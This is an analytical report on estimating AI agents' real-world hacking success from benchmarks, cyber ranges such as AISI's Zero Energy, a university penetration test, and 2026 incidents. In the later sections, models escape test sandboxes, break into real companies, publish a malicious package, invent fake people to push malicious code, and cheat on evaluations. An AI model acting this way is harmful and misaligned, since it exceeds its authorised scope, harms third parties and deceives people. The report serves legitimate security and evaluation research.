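The school's ten employees have had the same training, and one filter checks all their email. If one of them reports the false message, the administrator can warn the other nine. Suppose half of all schools train their staff well, and each employee has a 0.02 chance of being deceived at those schools and a 0.18 chance at the rest. The average chance is still 0.1, but the attacker succeeds at about 52% of schools instead of 65%. The agent's limits have a similar effect, because a technique it has not mastered will fail on every route that requires it.

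Dependence between steps usually helps the attacker. One administrator's password may open every machine, which makes the remaining steps nearly certain. Differences between networks also help. If each step were certain to succeed on half of all networks and had an 80% chance on the rest, an attacker would complete five steps 66% of the time, compared with the 59% the formula gives for the same average chance per step.

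The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) describes a case with most of these features. Its red team, which attacks organisations with their permission to test their defences, broke into a federal organisation through a known flaw in an unpatched web server. This is about as close as a real intrusion comes to a container task. The team took over the whole part of the network that contained the server, then got stuck because it had no credentials for the part that ran Windows.

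In parallel, the team got into the Windows part of the network by sending staff deceptive messages (phishing). There it found unsecured administrator credentials that let it move freely and take over the entire domain (the group of machines and accounts that Windows administrators manage together). It then used the organisation's trusted connections to break into an outside partner. A model that gave each Windows machine an independent chance of resisting the attack would have badly underestimated the damage.

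CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a second case, in which the red team went from the outer zone of a network to full control of the domain and several sensitive business systems. The organisation had found evidence of the early activity but did not act on it promptly. Both red teams were human, and CISA publishes such cases for their lessons, so they are poor evidence of how often attacks go this way.

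ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes the annual report of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, for the year to August 2026. In that year, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes: exploiting a public-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account, or exploiting a remote service. CVE-Bench covers the first route well, but it includes no staff who could hand over a password, and its rules forbid guessing one. Because the 88% combines all four routes, it does not show what share of incidents a container test could represent.

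### The Last Ones

Cyber ranges test whether an agent can combine the steps of an attack. In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, the agent starts without credentials and has to find flaws, steal passwords, move between four sections of the network and reach a protected database. AISI calls the simulated company small and weakly defended, and AISI planted a route for the agent to find.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between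 3 and 6 could easily be luck.

If the improvement was real, it may not have been large. Under the step formula, with 32 equally hard and independent steps, raising the overall success rate from 30% to 60% requires raising the success rate per step only from 96.3% to 98.4%. The steps are not equally hard, but the arithmetic explains why range scores can stay at zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly.

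The same arithmetic helps to explain why the token budget matters so much. An agent with a 0.9 chance of success at each of 32 steps would complete the attack about 3% of the time. If a larger budget let it retry any step it failed, with the same independent chance of success, each step would succeed with probability 0.99 and the whole attack 72% of the time. This case is idealised, because a second attempt does little to help an agent that does not know what to do.

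AISI found that raising the usual limits on agents changes their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and even how fast the best models appear to improve. In earlier work with Irregular, it also concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to measure recent models properly. A range result is therefore incomplete without its budget, and failure under a small budget is weak evidence that an attacker who can pay for a large one would also fail.

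### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

Unlike in The Last Ones, the builders planted no route to the goal, so they did not know whether the task was possible. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relaying another outlet's summary, adds that the NCSC's review found no complete route.

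Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the best published summary of the technical report, describes a network that runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. The network has three *forests*: corporate, management, and research and development. A forest is a self-contained Active Directory installation with its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over the corporate one does not automatically control the others.

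The network has several further protections:

- Staff log in through a single sign-on system.
- Administrators work from a dedicated machine, which keeps their credentials off ordinary computers.
- The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, so an intruder cannot easily read or alter it.
- Automated endpoint protection runs on the machines.

The agent started on its own machine, connected to the network but with no account on it. AISI told it to recover the *password hash* of the main administrator in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that Windows stores, and an intruder can sometimes use it in place of the password. The agent had no hints and no internet access.

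| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of that model between 10 and 13 November.

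According to AISI, both Astra models treated the hardened services as a research problem, forming hypotheses and testing them with experiments. They combined findings from different systems, built or repaired their own tools, and drew on knowledge of cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, where a model could make progress by recognising a planted weakness and applying a known method.

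The result surprised AISI, which built the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI said it had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and progress had still been faster.

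Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network. If the true success rate were below 78%, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time. But all 23 successes were on the same network, and more runs there cannot show how the models would do on a different one.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI cautioned that the model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a 50-million-token limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

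### How Zero Energy differs from a company's network

The simulated company lacks some defences that a real one might have, and it also lacks many of the openings.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the comparison with a real network |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Overstates what a user of the public versions could do |
| No security team, and no person or AI responding to alerts | Makes the attack easier than on a well-monitored network |
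| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, was off because it worked badly in the simulation | Makes the attack easier, perhaps considerably, since the goal was a login secret |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Makes the attack easier than on a network with current updates |
| A router error gave the agents access to internal systems | Makes the attack easier than AISI intended |
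| The network was small | Leaves less to search, but also fewer routes |
| No cloud services | Unclear, since they bring both defences and openings |
| No real users and no accumulation of old systems | Removes routes such as phishing and forgotten machines |
| The goal was a single administrator's hash | Leaves untested what the agents could have done with it, such as stealing data unnoticed |
| No internet, no human help and one set-up per model | Probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve |

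AISI also switched off Credential Guard's parent feature, virtualisation-based security, which uses the processor to isolate sensitive parts of Windows from the rest. The network has no cloud services, although AISI says that most organisations rely on cloud identity providers and that a network entirely on a company's own premises is now unusual.

The safeguards may stop someone who uses the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but not someone with an equally capable model whose weights are free to download. AISI estimated in July 2026 that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

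The router error matters most for a comparison with container tests. AISI had intended the agents to break into the machines on the outer edge of the network first, but the error let them skip that step and reach protected internal services, including the servers that manage the domains. They still had no credentials. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI described this position as "assumed compromise".

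The agents could therefore skip breaking into an exposed service from outside, the stage that most resembles a container task. The result is evidence about what they could do after getting in. The error alone did not make the range easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

The error arguably also made the range more realistic. On a network with no planted route, every opening is one that its builders overlooked, and AISI's own review missed this one. Companies misconfigure routers too, and models had already found an unplanned misconfiguration in AISI's cloud platform. But an unintended opening can also be a fault in the test, and AISI had reported in July that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The argument for realism is reasonable here because the agents still had to recover the correct hash from a network where they had no account.

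### The NCSC's reading

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote in its companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. He added that the test is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

He nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

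A test target may plausibly be harder to attack than a deployed system, contrary to the usual assumption, because few companies are likely to have had a specialist firm and a government agency check their network for five months before anyone attacked it. CISA's red team found unsecured administrator credentials in a federal organisation, the kind of weakness that Zero Energy's builders worked to avoid.

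Haigh's judgement is still an expert's impression, without an estimate of the share of networks at risk. The NCSC sees many incidents (it received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 of them), but the organisations affected may be worse protected than average. The agency also exists partly to persuade organisations to improve their defences.

A real company's largest advantage over the simulated one could be detection. According to Diario TI, Haigh said that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours. A team that reads its alerts around the clock would have many chances to interrupt an attack of that length, but an organisation that takes days to notice an intruder would be too late to stop it.

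Haigh expected open models with similar abilities to appear during 2027. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to apply security updates to exposed systems within hours. He said only the urgency of this advice was new.

### Range scores and container scores

By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 Sol solved slightly more than 90% of a set of CVE-Bench tasks, yet it solved Zero Energy in none of its runs. The two tests differ in much more than the number of machines, since CVE-Bench uses known flaws in web applications and Zero Energy uses a hardened Windows network. Still, the results show that a 90% container score does not imply anything close to a 90% chance of taking over a well-protected organisation.

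A modest difference in container scores can also become a large one on a network. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, a gap of 12 percentage points. On Zero Energy, Astra solved every completed run and Sol solved none. Astra may be somewhat more reliable at every stage, which would produce such a jump under the step formula, or there may be a single hard step that only Astra can manage. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Irregular found a smaller gap than Zero Energy's on its own long scenarios, where Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%.

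A low container score can also understate an agent's hacking ability, because an agent that is poor at exploiting web flaws might be good at phishing or at finding forgotten passwords. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has real staff to deceive, so ranges are better at adding the attack steps that container tests leave out than at adding alternative routes of attack.

To learn how much difficulty the network itself adds, testers would have to give the same model each service in a range as a separate task and compare those results with its score on the full range. If the model solved each of five services 90% of the time alone, multiplying those rates would predict 59% for a route through all five. A much lower score on the full range would suggest that agents have trouble searching the network or combining what they find, while a higher one would suggest that they reuse credentials or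 find shortcuts.

AISI plans a partial version of this comparison. According to Mathur, the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation between parts of the network and two starting positions, one outside and one inside. If a model then succeeded in every run from the inside but in only half of those from the outside, getting in would be the main obstacle on that network. A container score is most relevant to that stage.

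## What agents have done against live systems

Although AISI and SpecterOps secured Zero Energy, nobody used it outside the test. Evidence about systems in real use comes from laboratory attacks on current products, an authorised test on a university's network, and a series of unintended intrusions in 2026.

### Current products with no planted flaw

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark gives an agent a real product, such as a phone, router or database, and a security goal, such as reading the owner's messages. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. On each challenge, every model starts from the same position with the same tools and budget. The agent proves success by producing a secret that it can obtain only by reaching the goal.

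According to *FrontierCyber*, Irregular's post introducing the benchmark, products keep their normal defences where the test environment allows it. Components also run as they would in practice. For example, an image library runs inside a service that processes files, and the agent can use a flaw in the library only if it can reach it through that service. ExploitGym feeds input to libraries more directly.

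Nobody knows beforehand how to solve a challenge, or whether a solution exists. Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely researchers have already examined the code, and how many steps an attack would probably need. Irregular gives these results for two OpenAI models:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
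| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Sol's success rate hardly varied across the first three bands, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The bands are therefore a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for these models. Irregular acknowledges that individual predictions can be wrong and recommends interpreting results across the whole suite.

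The zeros in the Elite row may come from only a few challenges. Irregular does not say how many challenges the band contains, but if the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes imply that the other three bands contain at least about 200. That leaves at most about 30 for Elite. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, Astra would have a less than 1% chance of failing ten out of ten, but about an 8% chance of failing five out of five.

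Astra's 86 successes include known flaws as well as new ones, because some challenges use an older version of a product with a known flaw. The published results do not separate these challenges from the rest. Astra found several new flaws, including one in a widely used open-source database that let it run commands on the server. The newest release had this flaw, so an owner who had installed every update would still have been vulnerable. However, the attacker needs network access to the database, and many sites, like the WordPress task in CVE-Bench, keep theirs where only the application can reach it. Another new flaw let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them, but an attacker could use it only if the owner had installed a malicious app and granted it that permission.

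FrontierCyber is easier for the agent than attacking real deployments in some ways. Irregular resets each product between runs, and it mentions avoiding detection only as something future challenges could require. In some challenges, the agent starts with partial access, such as control of an ordinary app on the phone. FrontierCyber is harder in another way, because most of its products are current versions, while many owners run old ones with published flaws.

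FrontierCyber's great advantage over most evidence about real targets is that it records failures. Astra left 140 challenges unsolved, and Sol left 192. Irregular also checks for partial progress, which does not count as a solution. For example, it put an app with a distinctive name on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so if that name appears in an agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past the browser's restrictions.

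### The same models on isolated tasks

Irregular also ran both models on its Atomic Challenges, a suite of 22 narrow tasks in three fields, and on its longer scenarios. It had built the scenarios because it thought isolated tasks did not represent real attacks well enough, as it explains in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
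| Isolated vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% |

Astra and Sol score similarly on isolated exploitation tasks, where Astra's score is already at the maximum. On real products, Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. One company ran all the tests, so the results are easier to compare than those of two unrelated benchmarks, whose builders may use different agent programs, budgets and standards of success. The results suggest that a model with a high score on isolated exploitation can still fail often against real products, and that models with similar scores can perform very differently there.

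Astra's drop from 100% to 38% reflects the difficulty of finding a flaw as well as the difficulty of overcoming the product's defences. The isolated tasks are well-scoped, while many FrontierCyber challenges require the agent to find an unknown flaw, and some may have no solution. Irregular also made at least one target easier than its deployed version. Astra found a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and ran code in the affected process, but the testers had disabled the browser's sandbox. With the sandbox on, Astra would have needed a second flaw to escape it. To isolate the effect of realistic conditions, a test could give a model the same known flaw twice, once in a bare container and once in a normally configured product. FrontierCyber's older versions with known flaws could supply half of that comparison if Irregular published their results separately.

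Bare container tests rarely require evasion. Astra improved on Sol in every row of the table except that one. It solved 20 of the 22 isolated tasks at least once, and the two it never solved must both be evasion tasks, because it averaged 100% in the other two fields. With so few tasks, the models could differ in evasion ability despite scoring 52% and 51%. If they don't, Astra's advantage against a monitored organisation would have to come from needing fewer actions or less time, because each action would be about as conspicuous as Sol's.

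### An authorised test on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave AI agents and ten professional testers the same job on a large research university's computer science network, which was in daily use. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Seven subnets were open to the internet, and the other five required the university's VPN. Every tester received an ordinary student's account.

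The university had reasonable defences. It scanned for known flaws every month, set deadlines for fixing them and required a firewall on each machine. It also required intrusion detection and central logging for systems that it considered at moderate or high risk.

The researchers built an agent program, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to several sub-agents and a separate module checks their findings. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten, to match the time they had asked the professionals to spend. They also tried six set-ups of existing agent programs. Two refused the task and one stalled, and none of these found anything.

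The score adds up to 8 points for the severity of each finding to further points for its technical complexity.

| Tester | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
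| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed-model ARTEMIS came second overall, behind a professional who had studied the university's public systems before the timed work began. The overall score includes complexity, which doesn't in itself benefit an attacker, so severity alone may be a better guide to the danger. ARTEMIS also came second on severity, with 54 points from nine valid findings, which implies that at least three were critical, the highest level.

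Lin and colleagues also ran ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of isolated hacking puzzles. With both programs using GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the puzzles and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, with the same model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, whereas ARTEMIS could keep track of its work for much longer, which matters little in a short puzzle. Each combination of program and model ran on the network only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result is direct evidence that two agents with nearly equal scores on isolated tasks can perform very differently on a live network.

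The researchers then took four weaknesses that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version increasingly detailed hints. With the most detailed hints, it found three of the four. When told only which machine to examine, it found one. The paper's text and table disagree about which hints led to one of these successes. A one-day container test resembles the detailed-hint condition, because the agent knows both the target and the flaw. On a network of 8,000 machines, much of the work is finding which machine has which flaw.

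An agent attacking a live network also gets no confirmation that an attack has worked. ARTEMIS reported failed logins as successful because it misread the server's replies. CVE-Bench gives the agent a grading result, which would have corrected the mistake. In another case, an old server on the real network gave the agent an advantage. Modern browsers refused to open the server's management page, so the professionals gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS used the command line and broke in.

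The study cannot show whether the agents would have escaped detection, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The rules also prohibited phishing and anything likely to disrupt services. The limit of about ten hours put the agents at a disadvantage, since professional tests usually last one to two weeks.

All ten professionals found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a system, even though the university scanned its network every month. An attacker would have had several ways in. These results come from one university, which may be better prepared than most organisations because it invited testers, but its network may also be more open than a bank's. The models all date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test with newer ones.

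### The unintended intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been closed and then broken into real organisations.

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, and the company's processing software ran code hidden in it. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) later reported that the models behind the intrusion had combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws and had no access to the source code. The main attacker was an internal research model comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*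 (2026).

Hugging Face's system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, flagged the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the attack began on 9 July and ended on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access. By then the models had taken about 17,600 actions.

That number gives a rough check on the survival model for attacks under monitoring. Under that model, an attack that ended after 17,600 actions would suggest a risk of about 0.006% per action. Even at 0.1%, the lowest risk in the earlier table, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in 40 million. The comparison is crude because many agents were acting at once, and they may have taken thousands of actions after the first alert before anyone responded. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff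 within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a slow response was part of the problem.

OpenAI also found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to log in to four accounts on four other services during the incident, and to a few more in other evaluations. OpenAI was notifying the services, but it is unclear from its description whether any of them had already noticed.

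Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes much simpler weaknesses:

- **A company with the wrong name.** The builders of a test had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the invented company and attacked the real one instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
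- **A malicious package.** Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public collection of Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company whose malware scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company.
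- **A scan of the internet.** An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. The application had left credentials on an exposed debugging page and was also open to SQL injection.

Anthropic says the techniques were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

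Anthropic found a fourth case in August after searching about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed other organisations' systems in January.

Meta has disclosed much less. It attributed the intrusion to a security vulnerability in a third-party service, according to a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta did not name the company, and Huo (2026) calls the statement brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. It is unclear what kind of flaw the model used or whether the victim noticed.

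These cases show that models can break into deployed systems that contain no planted vulnerability. The difficulty varies widely. The attack on Hugging Face required previously unknown flaws, while some of Anthropic's cases required little more than a weak password or an exposed page. A model can therefore do harm without scoring high on container tests.

The conditions were unusual, however. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards of the public versions. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own cases. Claude had also been wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access, so it mistook most of the real systems for part of the exercise. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs. An attacker could deliberately mislead a model in the same way, or choose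 one that does not stop.

### Why the disclosures do not give a success rate

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which the model could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, which involved six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but it is not Claude's success rate when attacking real organisations, because in most of the runs the model presumably worked on the exercise and never attacked a real system. Calculating that rate would require the number of attempts on real systems, which Anthropic did not publish.

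The later search covered about 481 million transcripts and brought the total to four incidents. The number of incidents per transcript fell by a factor of thousands only because the search was larger, so it shouldn't be read as Claude's success rate at hacking.

The research model's scan of 9,000 targets looks like a better basis for estimating a success rate, since it resembles the start of a criminal campaign. But one victim in 9,000 may be far too low a rate for a determined attacker, because the model did not seriously attack each target or try to break into as many companies as it could. The rate may also be too high for a typical scan, because a run that scanned 9,000 targets and broke into none would not have been among the three incidents.

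Failed attacks on live systems are rarely reported. If an agent tries a few times to log in to a company's system and gives up, the company may never check its logs, and the agent's developer has no intrusion to disclose. If agents attacked 1,000 organisations and broke into five through weak passwords, the resulting disclosures would look the same as if they had attacked only six and broken into five.

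The victims probably also had weaker defences than average, because an agent that can choose among thousands of targets will get into the least protected ones. A partial exception is the company that Claude attacked because it shared its name with an invented one. Claude did not choose it because a scan had found it vulnerable, so it is closer to a company picked at random, but Anthropic disclosed the case only because the attack succeeded.

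These disclosures are less biased than Mandiant's figures in one respect. Mandiant's figures omit undiscovered intrusions, while Anthropic found its cases in the attacker's records, which can reveal intrusions that the victim missed. The first two victims Anthropic reached had both missed theirs. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often that happens, but the result fits the view that many organisations would not notice an agent in time.

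AISI's *Incident Report* contains a rare account of failed attacks. In July 2026, AISI ran a test 122 times across seven models with internet access deliberately left on. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and someone else who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

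AISI says that the most serious attempts failed and that it has found no resulting harm, though a few of the other actions had limited effects. It warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. The agent mainly attacked by deceiving people.

AISI's figure of 10 runs out of 122 includes every run with unauthorised actions, whether or not the actions worked, so it is not a success rate. Anthropic's six are runs that led to a break-in. The two tests also gave agents very different opportunities, because AISI had deliberately left the internet open and some of its agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise seem impossible.

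The developers already have most of the data needed to calculate a real success rate. Their transcripts should include both failed and successful attacks on live systems, and a reviewer could count both, grouped by type of target and the agent's effort. Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would have access to all the transcripts. A complete count would still cover only the organisations the agents happened to attack, but it would include those that kept them out.

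## From a container score to an estimate for deployments

A container score is a success rate under one set of conditions, while deployed systems run under many. To estimate how an agent would do across all of them, an evaluator can sort the deployments that run the vulnerable version into conditions that don't overlap, such as "exposed directly" and "behind a blocking filter". The estimate is then a weighted sum:

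average success = (share in condition 1 × success in condition 1) + (share in condition 2 × success in condition 2) + …

The shares must add up to 1. The container test supplies one of the success rates and none of the shares.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent exploits a certain web flaw in a bare container 60% of the time. All the numbers here are invented.

| Condition of the deployment | Share | Agent's success | Contribution |
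|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed directly, like the container | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Behind a filter that blocks attacks | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Settings remove a precondition | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| All deployments | 1.0 | | 0.24 |

The agent would break into 24% of these services through the flaw, so the container score of 60% overstates that rate by a factor of 2.5.

Now suppose that each organisation running the service also has ten other ways in, each of which works independently with probability 0.1. All ten fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.349. The attack on the flaw fails with probability 0.76. The agent therefore gets into the average organisation with probability 1 − 0.76 × 0.349, or about 0.73.

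The same container score is too high as an estimate of the danger to the service and too low as an estimate of the danger to the organisation. If every owner fixed the flaw, the agent would still have a 65% chance of success through the ten other routes, only 8 percentage points less than before. These figures assume that the routes are independent, but real routes rarely are, which would usually make the total smaller.

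For a criminal who attacks many organisations, the relevant number is the success rate multiplied by the number of targets. A 1% success rate over 10,000 targets gives an expected 100 victims. If each attempt costs $1, within the range Zhu and colleagues reported for GPT-4o on CVE-Bench, the campaign costs $10,000, or $100 per victim.

The expected number of victims is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent, but the spread of possible totals is very different. With independent outcomes, the total would usually be between 80 and 120. If there is a 1% chance that the attack works on every target and a 99% chance that it works on none, the expected number is still 100, but 99 campaigns in 100 produce no victims. A long campaign would probably also become less effective over time, because early victims would warn others and some owners would update their software.

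### Which terms anyone has measured

Success in the bare container is the best-measured term, but it is usually an average over many flaws, and the shares differ from flaw to flaw. A score of 60% could mean that the agent always succeeds on 24 of 40 flaws and never on the rest. If those 24 are the ones that depend on rare settings, combining the average score with the average shares gives too high an estimate.

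The evidence on how often attacks succeed behind a layer of defence varies in quality. ExploitGym's paired runs measure this reasonably well for memory protections, at least for the models tested. The only evidence for web application firewalls is PACEbench's three tasks, which had no control without the firewall. When a precondition is missing, the success rate can be set to zero without an experiment, but only if the preconditions were identified correctly, and Rapid7 found that some of the published preconditions for Tomcat were unnecessary.

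The shares, the number of other routes, and the agent's chance of success on each route are mostly guesses. The shares also have to be for deployments that still run the vulnerable version. An owner who hasn't updated a plugin for a year may be less likely than others to maintain a filter, so a survey of all websites could make the vulnerable ones look better protected than they are.

Changing the guesses in the example can matter more than changing the measured score:

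- If settings protected 80% of deployments instead of 40%, and the rest were split evenly between the other two conditions, average success would fall from 24% to 8%. If settings protected only 10%, it would rise to 36%.
- If the agent's success behind a filter were anywhere between 0 and 60%, the total would be between 18% and 36%.
- If a new model scored 90% in the container and did no better behind the filter, the total would rise to 33%.

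If a developer reports the last change to a decimal place but hasn't measured the first two, its estimate of deployed risk is very uncertain.

### SaferAI's risk models

The most detailed published attempt to get from benchmark scores to harm is by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for one kind of attacker, target and method. Each model multiplies four factors to estimate the expected damage per year:

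damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Of the nine scenarios, the one most like a CVE-Bench task involves moderately skilled criminals who exploit a small company's public-facing application and then hold its data to ransom. Murray and colleagues estimated each attack's probability of success by dividing it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. When any one of several techniques would complete a step, they used the rule for alternative routes.

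They linked these probabilities to two benchmarks: Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws from programmes that pay researchers to report them. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and measured a model's ability by the hardest task it could solve. Then they asked people to judge how likely an attacker with such a model would be to complete each step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier study that asked experts much the same question.

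Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates only for the small-company ransomware model, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That model alone required 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts.

The results suggest that AI systems available in 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. That finding and any number taken from the models depend on several assumptions.

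The method assumes that a benchmark score predicts success in an attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect the two, which is why they asked experts. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Neither benchmark tests deception, yet the scenario with the largest increase at 2025 capabilities was phishing by amateurs. That estimate must come almost entirely from Claude's prior assumptions about phishing.

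**A language model can stand in for the experts.** In the one scenario that both Claude and the human experts assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. At its most extreme, the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times Claude's. Claude also sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve a harder task, although it had been told that this model could also solve all the easier tasks. In two scenarios, AI reduced the estimated damage. The researchers attribute this partly to Claude's view that AI tools hinder skilled attackers and partly to the narrow ranges it gave around its estimates.

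**The attack follows a single path.** Every step in a model is necessary, with no alternative routes through the network. The models therefore capture how steps reduce an attacker's chances better than how extra routes increase them. Each step's probability also depends only on the step before it, which is exact only if completing a step requires completing all the earlier ones.

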